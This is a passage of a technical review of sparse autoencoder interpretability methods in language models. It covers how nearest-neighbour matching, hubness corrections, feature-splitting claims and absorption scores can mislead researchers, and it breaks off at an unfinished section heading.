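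The interpretability score measures how well a language model can use another model's description of a feature to predict which texts activate it. The nearly frozen dictionaries scored 0.87 and fully trained ones 0.90. The best restricted version also scored close to the fully trained ones at identifying a concept from a single feature (0.69 against 0.72) and at changing one fact in the model's output without disturbing others (0.73 against 0.72).

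The scores were close, but in tests with three training runs each, the fully trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on identifying concepts and 20 of 30 on changing facts. They also reconstructed the activations significantly better in all 30. Training clearly helps, but a good benchmark score is weak evidence that any particular direction is right.

Benchmarks can fail even when the right answers are known. Chanin built a perfect SAE from the planted features, and one common benchmark ranked it below 11 of 35 trained SAEs. On another benchmark, nearly every trained SAE had an accuracy above 99%, although their direction scores ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

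Korznikov and colleagues also provide evidence that shared starting values could explain some matches in the pruning study, as the previous section suggested. In one of their SAEs, the cosines between decoder directions and their starting values were still concentrated near 0.8 after 10% of training, or about 50 million tokens. Although the training settings differed, Borobia and colleagues trained on far fewer tokens, which makes it more plausible that some of their features matched because they had barely moved.

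Good reconstruction can be just as misleading. In *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, Plascencia (2026) planted 256 random directions in 64 dimensions and trained 200 standard ReLU SAEs. Full recovery required every planted direction to have its own match with a cosine of at least 0.95.

No SAE achieved this, although reconstruction was nearly perfect. Depending on the settings, the median best cosine averaged between 0.47 and 0.73, compared with about 0.33 for random directions, so the SAEs had learned something about the planted features. In the best setting with 256 SAE features, doubling the training raised the median only from 0.727 to 0.729. Another 3,300 SAEs trained with a faster method also failed, though a third of them could not have succeeded because they had only 128 features.

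Other SAE designs can do much better. Korznikov and colleagues planted 3,200 directions in 100 dimensions, and a TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them when all fired equally often. When some fired much less often than others, as in real text, it recovered 43%, and three other designs recovered 7% to 9%, mostly the most frequent ones. In these experiments and Plascencia's, cosine similarity correctly showed that most features were missing, while reconstruction quality was misleading.

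### A possible hub in GPT-2

The July 2026 audit also contains something close to a hub count for a real dictionary. For each of 83 concepts, such as astronomy, law and beekeeping, the researcher wrote eight prompts that involved the concept and eight that did not. The researcher took the difference between the average activations for the two sets as the concept's direction, then found the most similar decoder direction in a public SAE for GPT-2, again ignoring the sign.

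One feature was the closest match for eight of the 83 concepts, including astronomy, cryptography and law. Two others matched five concepts each, and a fourth matched four. If each concept had matched one of the dictionary's 24,576 features at random, the chance of at least two concepts sharing a match would have been only 13%.

*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* does not establish the cause. The feature could be a hub, or it could respond to something the concepts themselves share. The concept directions might also share a component that comes from the prompts, such as how the sentences end. An earlier batch that reused the same sentences with different country names produced more shared matches, which suggests that the prompts contribute.

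The eight cosines had absolute values from 0.30 to 0.70. Some were positive and others negative, so some of the concepts point partly along the feature's direction and others partly against it. Centring might therefore not help, as with opposed pairs, but a threshold would. A threshold of 0.5 would remove at least 15 of the 22 matches to these four features, because only seven of all 83 matches had a cosine of at least 0.5.

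### Which failures a correction could repair

Corrections such as CSLS and mutual proximity change which candidate ranks first. The original best match has the highest cosine, so any replacement has an equal or lower one. If a researcher still applies a threshold to the original cosine, a correction can remove a false match or replace it with another candidate, but it cannot produce a match for a feature that had none above the threshold.

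| Cause of failure | Example | Could a hubness correction help? | A more direct check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hubness | One GPT-2 feature is the closest match for eight varied concepts | Possibly, if a common direction is responsible | Count matches again after removing that direction |
| Encoder-decoder mismatch | A feature with the right direction never fires | No | Test it on inputs that contain the property |
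| Missing context | An update affects a target only in some states | No | Remove the update and measure the target |
| Weak baseline | Nearly frozen dictionaries score close to trained ones | No | Compare with random and frozen dictionaries |

### The missing experiment

None of these studies tested whether correcting for hubness finds more correct matches. The larger synthetic tests couldn't have tested this convincingly, because they used planted directions drawn uniformly at random, and theory predicts little hubness in that case.

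The SynthSAEBench software lets researchers change any part of the planted data, so they could add a common direction v. If r_i is a random direction perpendicular to v, each planted feature would be

d_i = a_i v + √(1 − a_i²) r_i

where a_i is the feature's cosine with v. Setting every a_i to zero gives a control without a common direction. If most features have a cosine of 0.1 with v and one has 0.3, that one would be the nearest neighbour of only about five others in the benchmark's 768 dimensions. With 0.2 and 0.6, it would be the nearest neighbour of several hundred. Giving half the features a negative a_i would test the case in which centring fails.

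The researchers would then train two SAEs from different starting values and use firing patterns to identify which planted feature each learned feature represents. Two learned features would be true counterparts if they represent the same planted one. This would identify the correct matches without using decoder cosine, at least for features that fire reliably. The researchers could then match the two dictionaries by plain cosine and by each correction, and count the correct matches.

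They should also count how often a feature with no counterpart receives a match. They could use the benchmark's planted hierarchies to check whether a correction wrongly penalises broad features that really are related to many narrower ones.

The benchmark already reports "uniqueness", the number of different planted features that are the best match for at least one learned feature, divided by the number of learned features. But uniqueness is a poor measure of hubness, because random directions would score about 0.88, and a planted feature that is the best match for 20 learned ones would lower the score by only about half a percentage point. Counting k-occurrences would be more sensitive to hubs.

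Hubs among the planted features might not appear in the trained dictionaries. About 34 planted features are active at once, with an average strength of about 4.5. If each has a cosine of 0.1 with v, together they add about 15 units along v to an activation vector whose usual length is 28. The SAE's constant vector b could absorb the average of this contribution, but not its variation between inputs. The researchers would therefore have to count k-occurrences in the trained dictionaries as well as among the planted directions. Each SAE takes only 15 to 20 minutes to train on one high-end GPU, so they could test many strengths of the common direction.

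## Feature splitting: which claims depend on nearest neighbours

A researcher who claims that a feature has split must identify which features in a larger dictionary are its children. Some researchers identify the children by decoder similarity, others by the inputs on which the features fire. Hubs among the decoder directions can distort only the results that rely on decoder similarity, and they distort them most when the method assigns every feature a parent.

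### Children without splitting

*Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes SAEs of 3,072 to 9,216 features trained on embeddings of scientific abstracts. To trace splitting, O'Neill and colleagues matched each feature of a larger SAE to the feature of a smaller one with the most similar decoder direction. They report no minimum cosine similarity for a match. Some features were near-copies of their match, some were plausible refinements, and some had little in common with it, either in meaning or in the abstracts on which they fired. O'Neill and colleagues suggest that the smaller SAE may not cover the topics of this last group.

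This rule assigns children even between unrelated dictionaries. Going from 3,072 features to 9,216 gives each feature of the smaller SAE three children on average, whatever the features represent. If the matches were random, the number of children per feature would follow a Poisson distribution with mean 3, and 80% of the features would have at least two children.

A common direction adds false parents with many more. Take the earlier example of a special feature that was the nearest neighbour of about 21 others, but with two dictionaries, one of 16,384 features and one of 65,536, in 2,304 dimensions. The dictionaries share nothing except a slight tilt. Ordinary features in both have a cosine of 0.1 with the common direction. In the smaller dictionary, the special feature has a cosine of 0.3 with it, and one further feature is perpendicular to it. Assigning each feature of the larger dictionary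 to its best match in the smaller one gives these average numbers of children:

| Feature in the smaller dictionary | Cosine with the common direction | Children, no minimum cosine | Children at 0.10 or more | Children at 0.15 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Special | 0.3 | 85 | 12 | 0 |
| Ordinary | 0.1 | 4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Perpendicular | 0 | 0.6 | 0.04 | 0 |

No feature has split here, yet 91% of the ordinary features have two or more children. The largest family of an ordinary feature would have about 14 members. The special feature has 85, so it would look like an unusually broad concept that the larger SAE had broken up.

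The perpendicular feature is close to being an antihub. It has a 57% chance of having no children, compared with 2% for an ordinary feature. A researcher who found no children might conclude that the larger SAE had lost the feature, and in this example that would be correct. However, the larger dictionary is missing every feature of the smaller one, including the ordinary features, 98% of which still have children. Having children therefore does not show that a feature has survived.

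The opposite mistake is also possible. Suppose a feature G in the smaller dictionary has a real but partial counterpart in the larger one, with a cosine of 0.30, but the counterpart has a cosine of 0.32 with a hub in the smaller dictionary. The counterpart then becomes a child of the hub, and G appears to have vanished. Searching the larger dictionary for G's nearest neighbour could still find the counterpart.

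A strict threshold removes these false children, as it did the false neighbours. Doubling both cosines with the common direction would make the special feature the parent of about 33,000 features, but none of them would have a cosine much above 0.19 with the special feature. False children would need cosines of about 0.4 or more with the common direction to pass a threshold of 0.4, and typical values in the GPT-2 dictionaries are well below that.

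Child counts based only on best matches are therefore weak evidence of splitting. Researchers need at least to compare them with the Poisson counts and check whether the children in the largest families fire on inputs where the parent also fires.

### What a threshold counts as new

Weak hubs therefore have little effect on the rule that Leask and colleagues use, which calls a feature new if its highest cosine similarity is below 0.7 or 0.4. The share of features that the rule counts as new is still uncertain for other reasons.

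*Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, the forum post that preceded their paper, gives the counts for GPT-2 SAEs of 768 and 1,536 features. In the larger SAE, 657 features had a cosine similarity of 0.7 or less with their nearest neighbour in the smaller one. When the researchers added features to the smaller SAE one at a time, the reconstruction error fell for 628 of these 657, but also for 281 of the other 879, which the cosine rule classes as familiar. So 43% of the larger SAE's features are new by cosine similarity (the post's summary says about 35%), while 59% lower the reconstruction error.

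Some of those 281 may not carry new information. The sparsity penalty in these SAEs makes activations too small, so a near-copy of an existing feature could lower the reconstruction error just by adding back the missing activation. The reconstruction test is still good evidence that larger SAEs learn some things that smaller ones miss, and it doesn't depend on finding the right neighbour.

One of the new features fires on "make sure". Its three closest features in the smaller SAE have cosines of 0.35, 0.30 and 0.30, and they respond respectively to words like "suggest" and "note", words like "surely" and "probably", and words about protection and privacy. The best of 768 random directions would have a cosine of only about 0.11, so the similarity isn't due to chance. It could come from a common direction or from a slight overlap in what the features do. Either way, a search with no threshold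 would classify the "make sure" feature as a child of the "suggest" feature. The reconstruction results are evidence against that classification, because the smaller SAE's average error is 0.59 higher on inputs where the "make sure" feature fires than on other inputs, twice the difference for the larger SAE.

A strict threshold can also reject real parents. In the discussion below the post, a reply describes a weekday feature in the 768-feature SAE that splits into features for individual days in an SAE of 49,152. The weekday feature seems to lie close to the mean of the day features. If a parent points along the mean of m children, and each pair of children has a cosine of c, then the parent's cosine with each child is

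√((1 + (m − 1)c) / m)

For seven days with c = 0.3, the similarity between the parent and each child is 0.63. The parent is closer to every child than the children are to each other, so it is a harmless hub within its family. But with a threshold of 0.7, all seven children would count as new. They would reach that threshold only if c were at least 0.41, whereas they would reach a threshold of 0.4 with c as low as 0.02.

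The threshold also limits how many parents a feature can have. Leask and colleagues found features in larger SAEs that were similar to several features in a smaller one, and they interpret these as combinations, such as "blue square" from "blue" and "square". The squared cosines between one direction and a set of mutually perpendicular directions can't add up to more than 1, so a feature can have at most two perpendicular parents at a threshold of 0.7 but up to six at 0.4. The two thresholds are about equally far above chance, but an equal mixture of three perpendicular features, which has a cosine of 0.58 with each, would count as new in their GPT-2 dictionaries and as familiar in Gemma Scope.

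To study combinations without relying on links, the researchers trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of the one with 49,152 features. This "meta-SAE" had 2,304 features and used about four of them to reconstruct each direction. It explained 55% of the variance, and its features were often interpretable. For example, it decomposed a feature for Albert Einstein into features including science, famous people and Germany.

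One of their checks would probably have exposed a strong hub. They replaced each of the meta-SAE's directions with the most similar direction from an ordinary SAE and retrained only the encoder. Reconstruction became only slightly worse. If hundreds of the directions had shared one hub as their nearest neighbour, the replacement would have left far fewer distinct directions, and reconstruction should have worsened more.

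Claims about vanished features need one more baseline, because some features fail to match even when the width stays the same. Peng and colleagues measured this for SAEs trained on Google's text-embedding model gemini-embedding-2, using one-to-one matches at a cosine of 0.7. Of the features in an SAE of 4,096, 27% lacked a match in at least one of five larger SAEs, but 13% also lacked a match in an SAE of the same width with different starting values. For an SAE of 32,768 features, the shares were 52% and 46%. Most of the apparent turnover at that width could therefore come from the randomness of training. (Shared starting values don't explain the matches that did occur, since repeating the comparison with a different seed for the smaller SAE gave nearly the same results.)

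### Maps and firing patterns

Bricken and colleagues illustrated splitting with a map of decoder directions from dictionaries of 512, 4,096 and 16,384 features. They drew it with UMAP, which linked each feature to its 15 nearest neighbours by cosine. The features for base64 and for Arabic script formed tight clusters, and the larger dictionaries contributed more features to each cluster.

A feature's position on this map is weak evidence about that feature, because features could be placed together because of a hub even if their closest neighbours are no closer than chance. In this 512-dimensional space, the closest neighbour expected by chance has a cosine of about 0.17.

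The base64 example, however, does not depend on the map. The smallest dictionary's single base64 feature seemed to fire on all base64 text, and the three features that replaced it together covered those tokens. The researchers also found by hand that one feature for the token "P" had been replaced by many features for "P" in different contexts.

They drew a graph of how their mathematical features split and merge across the dictionaries, based on when the features fire. For each pair, they computed the cosine between the two features' activations twice, once on the tokens where one feature fires and once on the tokens where the other does. They linked the pair if the higher value exceeded about 0.4, a threshold they chose partly to keep the graph readable.

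Decoder hubs can't affect this graph, but very frequent features could. Suppose a feature fires on every token with constant strength. On the tokens where a second feature fires, the cosine between their activations is the second feature's mean activation divided by the square root of its mean squared activation. If the second feature's activations have a standard deviation equal to their mean, the cosine is 0.71. The constant feature would therefore link to almost every other feature and look like their parent. Such a hub is at least easy to recognise by how often the feature fires.

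The same caution applies to the "feature families" of O'Neill and colleagues, which group a broad feature with narrower ones from the same SAE. They link two features if one fires on more than 10% of the abstracts on which the other fires, then keep the strongest links that form a tree. On average, a feature that fires on more than 10% of all abstracts would pass this test even with an unrelated feature. The researchers used only features whose descriptions predicted their activity well, which may have excluded vague features that fire often.

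Peng and colleagues built a stricter version for an SAE with 131,072 features. The parent must fire on roughly 70% or more of the child's inputs, and this share must be at least five times the parent's overall firing rate. The second condition excludes any parent that fires on more than a fifth of all inputs, so a feature can't count as a parent of every other feature just because it fires on almost everything. The search found 114,762 parent–child pairs, including a chain from food to potatoes to hash browns. These pairs show that broad and narrow features coexist in one dictionary, but they don't show that the narrow ones came from splitting.

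### Splitting tested with labelled words

Chanin and colleagues test for splitting without searching for neighbours. They take a property with known answers, the first letter of a word, and train a probe to detect it from all the features of one SAE. A penalty pushes most of the probe's weights to zero. They then rank the features by the size of their weights and train new probes on only the top feature, the top two, and so on up to 15. If adding a feature raises the probe's F1 score by more than 0.03, they count that feature as part of a split.

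In one Gemma Scope SAE with about 16,000 features, adding a second feature raised the score for L sharply but hardly changed the score for N. One of the two L features responded to lower-case letters and the other to upper-case letters. Across all the Gemma Scope SAEs with about 16,000 and 65,000 features, splits were more common when fewer features were active at once.

Hubs among the decoder directions cannot affect this result, but it shows only that one SAE spreads a property over several features. Splitting in the original sense also requires that a smaller SAE had a single feature for that property. The method also needs labels, and the number of splits depends on the cut-off. If one feature detects 90% of the right words with no false alarms, a second feature that raises this to about 96% is enough to count as a split.

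Peng and colleagues come closer to the original claim by following one property across SAEs of different widths. In each SAE, they chose the single feature that best detected words starting with "a". The table shows the share of words in each of four groups on which that feature fired.

| First two letters | 512 features | 2,048 features | 131,072 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| ab | 96% | 24% | 95% |
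| ah | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| ap | 88% | 34% | 93% |
| as | 99% | 39% | 98% |

In the SAE with 2,048 features, separate features for words starting with "ab", "ap" and "as" each detected 78% to 89% of their own group. This shows, without relying on decoder similarity, that a feature for the whole letter had split. The largest SAE had a general "a" feature as well as the narrower ones. These results are the best available evidence that splitting is real, although they come from a text-embedding model and spelling may not be typical of other properties.

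### Three explanations for splitting

Knowing which features a feature split into doesn't explain why it split. Bricken and colleagues conjectured that a language model has clusters of similar "true features", and that a small dictionary summarises each cluster with a few broader features. On this view, a larger dictionary describes the same clusters in more detail.

A second explanation is that some features have several dimensions and an SAE has to cover them with single directions. The months of the year, for example, lie around a circle in some models. If an SAE could use only one feature per input, it would need 32 evenly spaced directions to reconstruct every point on a circle to within 10% of its radius, and 63 to get within 5%. If it could use two features at once, it could reconstruct every point exactly with four directions.

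*Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* proves a general version of this. For a feature with d dimensions and length t, and an SAE that can use at most k < d directions for it, the number of directions N needed to keep the error below ε satisfies

N ≥ C (t/ε)^((d − k)/k)

where C does not depend on ε. The theorem assumes that the feature's values fill out at least a small region in all d dimensions. With d = 6 and k = 1, making the error ten times smaller multiplies the bound by 100,000. With k = 3, it multiplies it by only ten.

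The theorem makes splitting unavoidable only when k is smaller than d. An SAE with 40 active features per token can often use two of them to represent a circle, so the theorem alone doesn't explain why months or weekdays split. A second proof in the paper covers that case for SAEs trained with a penalty on the sum of activations. As in the absorption example with "short", representing an input with one direction that points straight at it requires a smaller sum of activations than combining two directions. Adding directions between the existing ones therefore lowers the training loss, even though the existing ones can already represent the circle.

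The proof does not extend to TopK, which has no such penalty, but an experiment suggests that TopK SAEs can split features too. It counted the SAE features that carried 90% of an artificial feature's reconstruction. For 16-dimensional artificial features, lowering the limit on active SAE features from 64 to 32 raised this count from about 32 to 647. For four-dimensional ones, the count stayed near eight. Reconstruction also became worse at the lower limit, so the extra features didn't make up for having fewer active at once.

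Checking for hubs wouldn't distinguish this explanation from the first. Michaud and colleagues trained SAEs with 4, 8 and 24 features on points from a circle. If the directions in each SAE are evenly spaced, each feature in the smallest SAE has about six children in the largest, all with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to their parent. There is no hub, and every child resembles its parent, but the larger SAE has divided a continuous circle into smaller pieces without finding any new concepts.

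It is unclear whether this happens on a large scale. In their model, it depends on how fast the gain from each extra feature on the same circle or surface shrinks, compared with how fast properties of the data become rarer. If the gain shrinks more slowly, an ever smaller share of a growing dictionary goes to new properties. But when the artificial data also varied in distance from the centre, the SAEs stopped adding useful pieces early. The scarcity of very close neighbours in Gemma Scope also counts against fine coverage, in which neighbouring directions would have cosines near 1 (0.98 for 32 directions evenly spaced around a circle). It doesn't rule out coarser coverage, since with eight evenly spaced directions the cosine between neighbours is only 0.71.

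The third explanation treats splitting as a temporary result of a limited budget. Peng and colleagues assume that a model builds its representations from a fixed set of "atomic" features, with only a few present in any one input. They prove that a well-trained SAE with m features recovers an atomic feature if it occurs often enough:

p_i ≥ C × T(m)

Here p_i is the share of inputs that contain feature i, and T(m) is the sum of these shares for all atomic features beyond the m most common. As m grows, T(m) shrinks, and rarer features pass the test. The theorem requires the SAE to use the right number of active features. It guarantees recovery of only a small part of the dictionary, though SAEs recovered far more in the researchers' simulations.

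Their account of splitting uses a parent, "pet", and two children, "dog" and "cat". An SAE with one feature to spare for this family learns a mixture that fires on all pets. With two, it learns "pet plus dog" and "pet plus cat", so no feature fires on all pets and the parent seems to have split. With three, it can learn all of them separately. The words starting with "a" follow this pattern. In the SAE with 2,048 features, the direction for "ab" was a mixture of the largest SAE's "ab" and "a" directions, with weights of 0.85 and 0.36. (This treats the largest SAE's features as atomic, which is part of what the theory has to establish.)

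A tight limit on active features may matter more than the width of the dictionary. When Peng and colleagues let smaller SAEs use 128 active features, as the largest did, instead of 32 or 64, the parent feature was no longer lost. However, they retrained only three of the smaller widths this way, not including 2,048.

Features for different two-letter beginnings that start with "a" had a median cosine of 0.144 with each other in an SAE of 32,768 features, but 0.008 in one with 131,072 features and a higher limit on active features. Under the theory, narrow features that no longer contain the parent's direction need not be close to the parent or to each other. A family tree based on decoder similarity would then work best for SAEs that mix features together and miss the hierarchy in SAEs that separate them properly.

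Leask and colleagues reach nearly the opposite conclusion, finding that large dictionaries are full of combinations like "blue square". The sparsity of the SAEs may explain part of the disagreement. Leask and colleagues' GPT-2 SAEs grew from 768 features to 98,304, but the average number active per token rose only from 35 to 44, while the limit on active features in the atomic-features study rose from 32 to 128. The two studies also used different kinds of models and SAEs. Retraining the widest GPT-2 SAEs with more active features would show whether the combinations split into separate features, and tests on labelled properties could measure this without a neighbour search.

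## Feature absorption: what the score measures and what a correction would hide

A general feature affected by absorption still looks normal on its strongest examples, so Chanin and colleagues search for the inputs on which it fails to fire. Their score barely uses decoder similarity, so hubs can hardly distort it. Hubness corrections are a bigger concern, because absorption can turn a general feature into a real hub, which a correction may penalise as if it were spurious.

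### The absorption score, step by step

The task is to name the first letter of a word. The prompt lists some words with their first letters and then gives a new word for the model to complete in the same way. For each letter, Chanin and colleagues train a probe on the model's activations at the new word, using 80% of the words and keeping the rest for testing. They then score an SAE in four steps:

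1. Find the features that detect the letter, with the same probing test they use for splitting.
2. Collect the words for which the probe gives the right letter but none of these features fires.
3. For each of these words, estimate what would happen if each active feature were set to zero. The effect is the change in the correct letter's logit (the model's raw score for it) minus the average logit of the other 25 letters.
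4. Count the word as a case of absorption if the feature with the largest effect leads the runner-up by at least 1.0 and has a cosine above 0.025 with the probe's direction.

The absorption rate is the number of cases divided by the number of words the probe classifies correctly.

The cosine condition is weak. In the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2B, the threshold of 0.025 is only 1.2 standard deviations above zero, the average cosine between random directions. About one random direction in nine would pass, or about 1,900 features in a dictionary of 16,384. In the SAE with the "short" example, an average token activates 59 features, and about seven of those would pass by chance.

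Chanin and colleagues describe the condition as a quick way to avoid running the slower test on features that obviously don't point along the probe, and they expect almost any threshold between 0 and 0.05 to work equally well. Most of the absorbing features they found had cosines of about 0.05 to 0.15 with the probe. Cosines near 0.15 are far above what chance would produce, but in a dictionary of 16,384 random directions, about 130 would exceed 0.05.

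The evidence for absorption therefore comes from setting features to zero. On the word "short", the effect of the "short" feature was above 6, while every other feature's was well below 0.5. A case like this easily exceeds the required lead of 1.0, and the researchers report that any threshold from 0.5 to 3.0 would work.

A large effect could have another cause. A feature for the word "short" identifies the current word, and the model may have learned its spelling, so removing the feature could hurt the answer even if the feature had absorbed nothing. The researchers ruled this out for "short" by removing the probe's direction from the feature's decoder direction and repeating the test. The effect disappeared, so the small component along "starts with S" had caused it. This control is the most convincing part of the example, but the score does not include it for the other cases.

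Hubs are unlikely to produce false cases of absorption. A hub with a small positive cosine to all 26 probes would pass the cosine condition for every letter. But if it raised all 26 logits by similar amounts, setting it to zero would hardly change the difference between the correct letter's logit and the others.

The score probably misses a lot of absorption. It doesn't count words where the general feature still fires weakly or where several features share the absorbed direction. It also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, because by then the model has copied the first letter to the position where it will answer, so changing the activations at the original word has little effect. Even so, the researchers found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, and more of it in wider and sparser ones.

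### What SAEBench changed

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a collection of eight tests for SAEs, adapted the score so that it would work in every layer. Their version drops the ablation test. It measures how much each feature adds to the reconstruction along the probe's direction p, which is its activation times the cosine between its decoder direction and p. The score for a word is

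absorption = A / (A + M)

where M is the contribution of the letter's main features and A is the contribution of the absorbing ones. The score is zero if M already accounts for everything the activation vector contains along p. A main feature that fires weakly now counts as partly absorbed, and several features can share the absorption.

The result depends on which features count towards A. The method can set a minimum cosine with the probe, a minimum share of the activation's component along p, and a maximum number of absorbing features. The published settings of −1, 0 and the size of the dictionary disable all three limits, so any other active feature with a positive cosine to the probe adds to A.

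A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose the main feature has a cosine of 0.6 with the probe, about the value for "starts with S", and 59 other features with random directions fire equally strongly. Nothing has been absorbed, but the positive random cosines still add up to about 0.55 on the words that qualify, which gives a score of 0.48. About half of all words qualify, so the average over all words is 0.24. With a minimum cosine of 0.1, it would be zero.

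*Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* describes the benchmark's rule differently, with at most three absorbing features, a minimum cosine of 0.1 and a minimum share of 40%. It also reports "full absorption", which requires the main features to be inactive and a single feature to supply at least 40% of the component, but lowers the minimum cosine to 0.025. About one random direction in four would meet that minimum in GPT-2's 768 dimensions.

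This difference affects the results for TopK SAEs with 24,576 features and 60 active per token, where mean absorption was 11.6% and full absorption was 22.0%. Any case of full absorption with a cosine of at least 0.1 would also score 1 under the mean absorption rule, so at least 10 of the 22 percentage points come from absorbing features with cosines between 0.025 and 0.1. The cosine condition had little effect on the original score, but here it decides nearly half the cases, without an ablation test to support it.

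The blogger kubadvorak, in *Does the standard SAE feature-absorption metric over-report?*, compared the projection and ablation scores on a different property, whether a word is capitalised. The projection score, counting only a single dominant feature, was 0.12, compared with 0.03 for random directions. With the ablation score, there were no cases of absorption among 727 candidate tokens in Gemma-2-2B or 273 in Gemma-2-9B. Chance doesn't explain a projection score four times the baseline, so something other than the main features probably carries part of the capitalisation direction, but there was no sign that the model used it. The comparison covers only one property, and an ablation score can also be zero because the chosen output doesn't depend on the property.

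Comparisons between SAE designs are unstable too. In Gemma-2-2B, Karvonen and colleagues found the least absorption in Matryoshka SAEs, which must also reconstruct the activations using only the first part of the dictionary. In GPT-2, the subspace study found that Matryoshka SAEs had the most first-letter absorption at 120 and 240 active features per token, averaging 37.5% and 52.1%, compared with 21.7% and 23.1% for TopK. Allowing more active features also reduced absorption in Gemma but increased it in GPT-2. These differences could be due to the model as much as the scoring rule, since Karvonen and colleagues also saw different patterns in the small model Pythia-160M and suspect that small models represent such properties less robustly.

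### How absorption creates a real hub

Neither score uses nearest neighbours, but a researcher without labels may well look for absorption in the cosine similarities between decoder directions. In toy models, Chanin and colleagues showed how absorption changes these directions. They used four perpendicular features in 50 dimensions and let one, the child, occur only together with another, the parent. The SAE learned the parent's direction correctly, but its decoder direction for the child was a mixture of parent and child.

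They also proved that this lowers the training loss. Let p be the parent's direction, q the child's and δ the degree of absorption, from 0 to 1. The weights are

- parent: encoder p − δq, decoder p
- child: encoder q, decoder q + δp

When both are present, the parent's feature fires at 1 − δ and the child's at 1, and the reconstruction is exact for every δ. As δ rises from 0 to 1, the sum of the activations falls from 2 to 1. In the proof, the child's decoder direction has length greater than one when δ is above 0. If we rescale it to length one, the sum still falls as δ rises, but only to 1.41, as in the earlier arithmetic for "short".

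The cosine between the parent's and the child's decoder directions is

c = δ / √(1 + δ²)

With full absorption, the cosine c between parent and child is 0.71. If the parent has several children whose own directions are perpendicular to one another, two siblings share only the parent's direction, so their cosine is c², or 0.5 with full absorption. Since c² is always smaller than c, the parent is the nearest neighbour of all its children. This hub is real, because each child has taken over part of the parent's function.

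Whether the parent stands out in a count of k-occurrences depends on k and on the number of children. With ten children and k = 1, the parent appears in at least ten lists, while the highest count expected in a random dictionary is about seven. With k = 10, each of the eleven family members has the other ten as its neighbours, so the parent's count is no higher than its children's. With a hundred children and the same k, the parent would stand out again, because it would appear in a hundred lists and the average child would appear in about nine from within the family.

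Trained dictionaries may be quite different from this. The cosine with the probe for S is 0.12 for the "short" feature and about 0.6 for the general feature. If the two features share nothing else, their cosine with each other is 0.12 × 0.6, or about 0.07. In a random dictionary of 16,384 directions, a given feature would have four or five unrelated features closer to it than that. So the best-known example of absorption might not make the general feature a hub, and a neighbour search could miss the absorption with or without a correction.

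### A parent with ten children

Where absorption is strong enough to produce a hub, a correction can hide it. Take the family of eleven with cosines of 0.71 and 0.5, and suppose every other feature in the dictionary is at the chance level of about 0.08. With k = 10, the average neighbour cosine that CSLS subtracts is 0.71 for the parent. For a child, whose neighbours are the parent and nine siblings, it is (0.71 + 9 × 0.5)/10 = 0.52. So

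CSLS(parent, child) = 1.41 − 0.71 − 0.52 = 0.19 (before rounding the terms)

Two features outside the family might have a cosine of only 0.30 with each other and no other neighbours above chance. Their averages would both be 0.10, and their score would be 0.60 − 0.20 = 0.40. Sorting pairs by CSLS would place this weak match above all ten links between the parent and its children, and a cut-off of 0.3 would keep the match but remove those links.

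The penalty grows with the number of children until they fill the parent's neighbour list:

| Children | Parent's average cosine | Child's average cosine | CSLS, parent and child |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 1.13 |
| 3 | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.92 |
| 5 | 0.39 | 0.31 | 0.71 |
| 10 or more | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.19 |

The more a feature has been absorbed, the less its links seem to matter. A larger k helps. With k = 50, the score for the parent and one of its ten children rises to about 1.0, while the weak match stays a little above 0.4. But a researcher who doesn't know the size of the families can't be sure k is large enough.

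The correction causes problems only when scores are compared across different features. Two siblings have a CSLS score of 1.00 − 0.52 − 0.52 = −0.04, so the parent remains each child's top neighbour. A researcher who takes each feature's best match by CSLS and then applies a threshold to the raw cosine would keep all ten links.

Mutual nearest neighbours, by contrast, keeps only one of the parent's ten links, because the parent can have only one nearest neighbour. Mutual proximity can even replace the parent at the top of a child's list. The children's cosines with the parent always differ slightly, so one child ranks last. Nine other features are closer to the parent than that child is, and all nine lower the pair's score. If that child and one of its siblings are each other's closest siblings, only the parent lowers their score, so the sibling scores higher than the parent.

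Centring would leave this family almost unchanged, because eleven features have little effect on the mean of all 16,384 features. It is therefore the safer choice for studying hierarchies, although it misses local hubs.

### Mixing without a hierarchy

A child feature's direction can tilt towards its parent even if the child doesn't depend completely on it. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) argue in *Sparse but Wrong* that if the limit on active features is too low, SAEs mix any features that tend to fire together.

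In their smallest experiment, five perpendicular features each occur in 40% of inputs, so two are present on average. Feature 0 is positively correlated with the other four, which are not correlated with one another. An SAE limited to an average of two active features per input recovered all five directions. When the researchers lowered the limit to 1.8 and started training from the correct solution, the SAE moved away from it, and the decoder directions for the other four features each gained a component of feature 0. When they made the correlations negative, the components became negative.

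The same algebra as for absorption applies. If each of the four directions has a cosine of a with feature 0, any two of them have a cosine of a². If a is positive, feature 0 becomes the nearest neighbour of the other four. If a is negative, the four are still slightly similar to one another but point away from feature 0, which becomes an antihub. In both cases, the neighbour lists reflect which features occur together in the training text and a setting that the researcher chose, so they provide little evidence about what the features mean.

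Training favours the mixture because it reconstructs better. In a larger test with 50 features, 11 of them present on average, an SAE limited to five active features had a squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the correct dictionary under the same limit.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest detecting such mixing from the decoder alone, by averaging the absolute cosine over all pairs of features. In the test with 50 features, this average was lowest when the SAE had the correct number of active features. For SAEs of 32,768 features trained on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, it was lowest near the number of active features at which small groups of features best detected labelled properties. By their main measure, which uses projections of activations onto decoder directions, that number was around 200 per token. Most of the public SAEs they looked up have fewer than 100.

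If they are right, many public dictionaries contain more mixing than necessary, and some of it could create hubs. The average cosine can't show whether it does, because one hub whose cosine with every other feature is 0.1 higher than normal would raise the average over 32,768 features by only about 0.000006. Counting k-occurrences in their series of SAEs would test this directly. If mixing is a major cause of hubness, hubness should increase as the number of active features falls.

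### What optimal training implies about cosines

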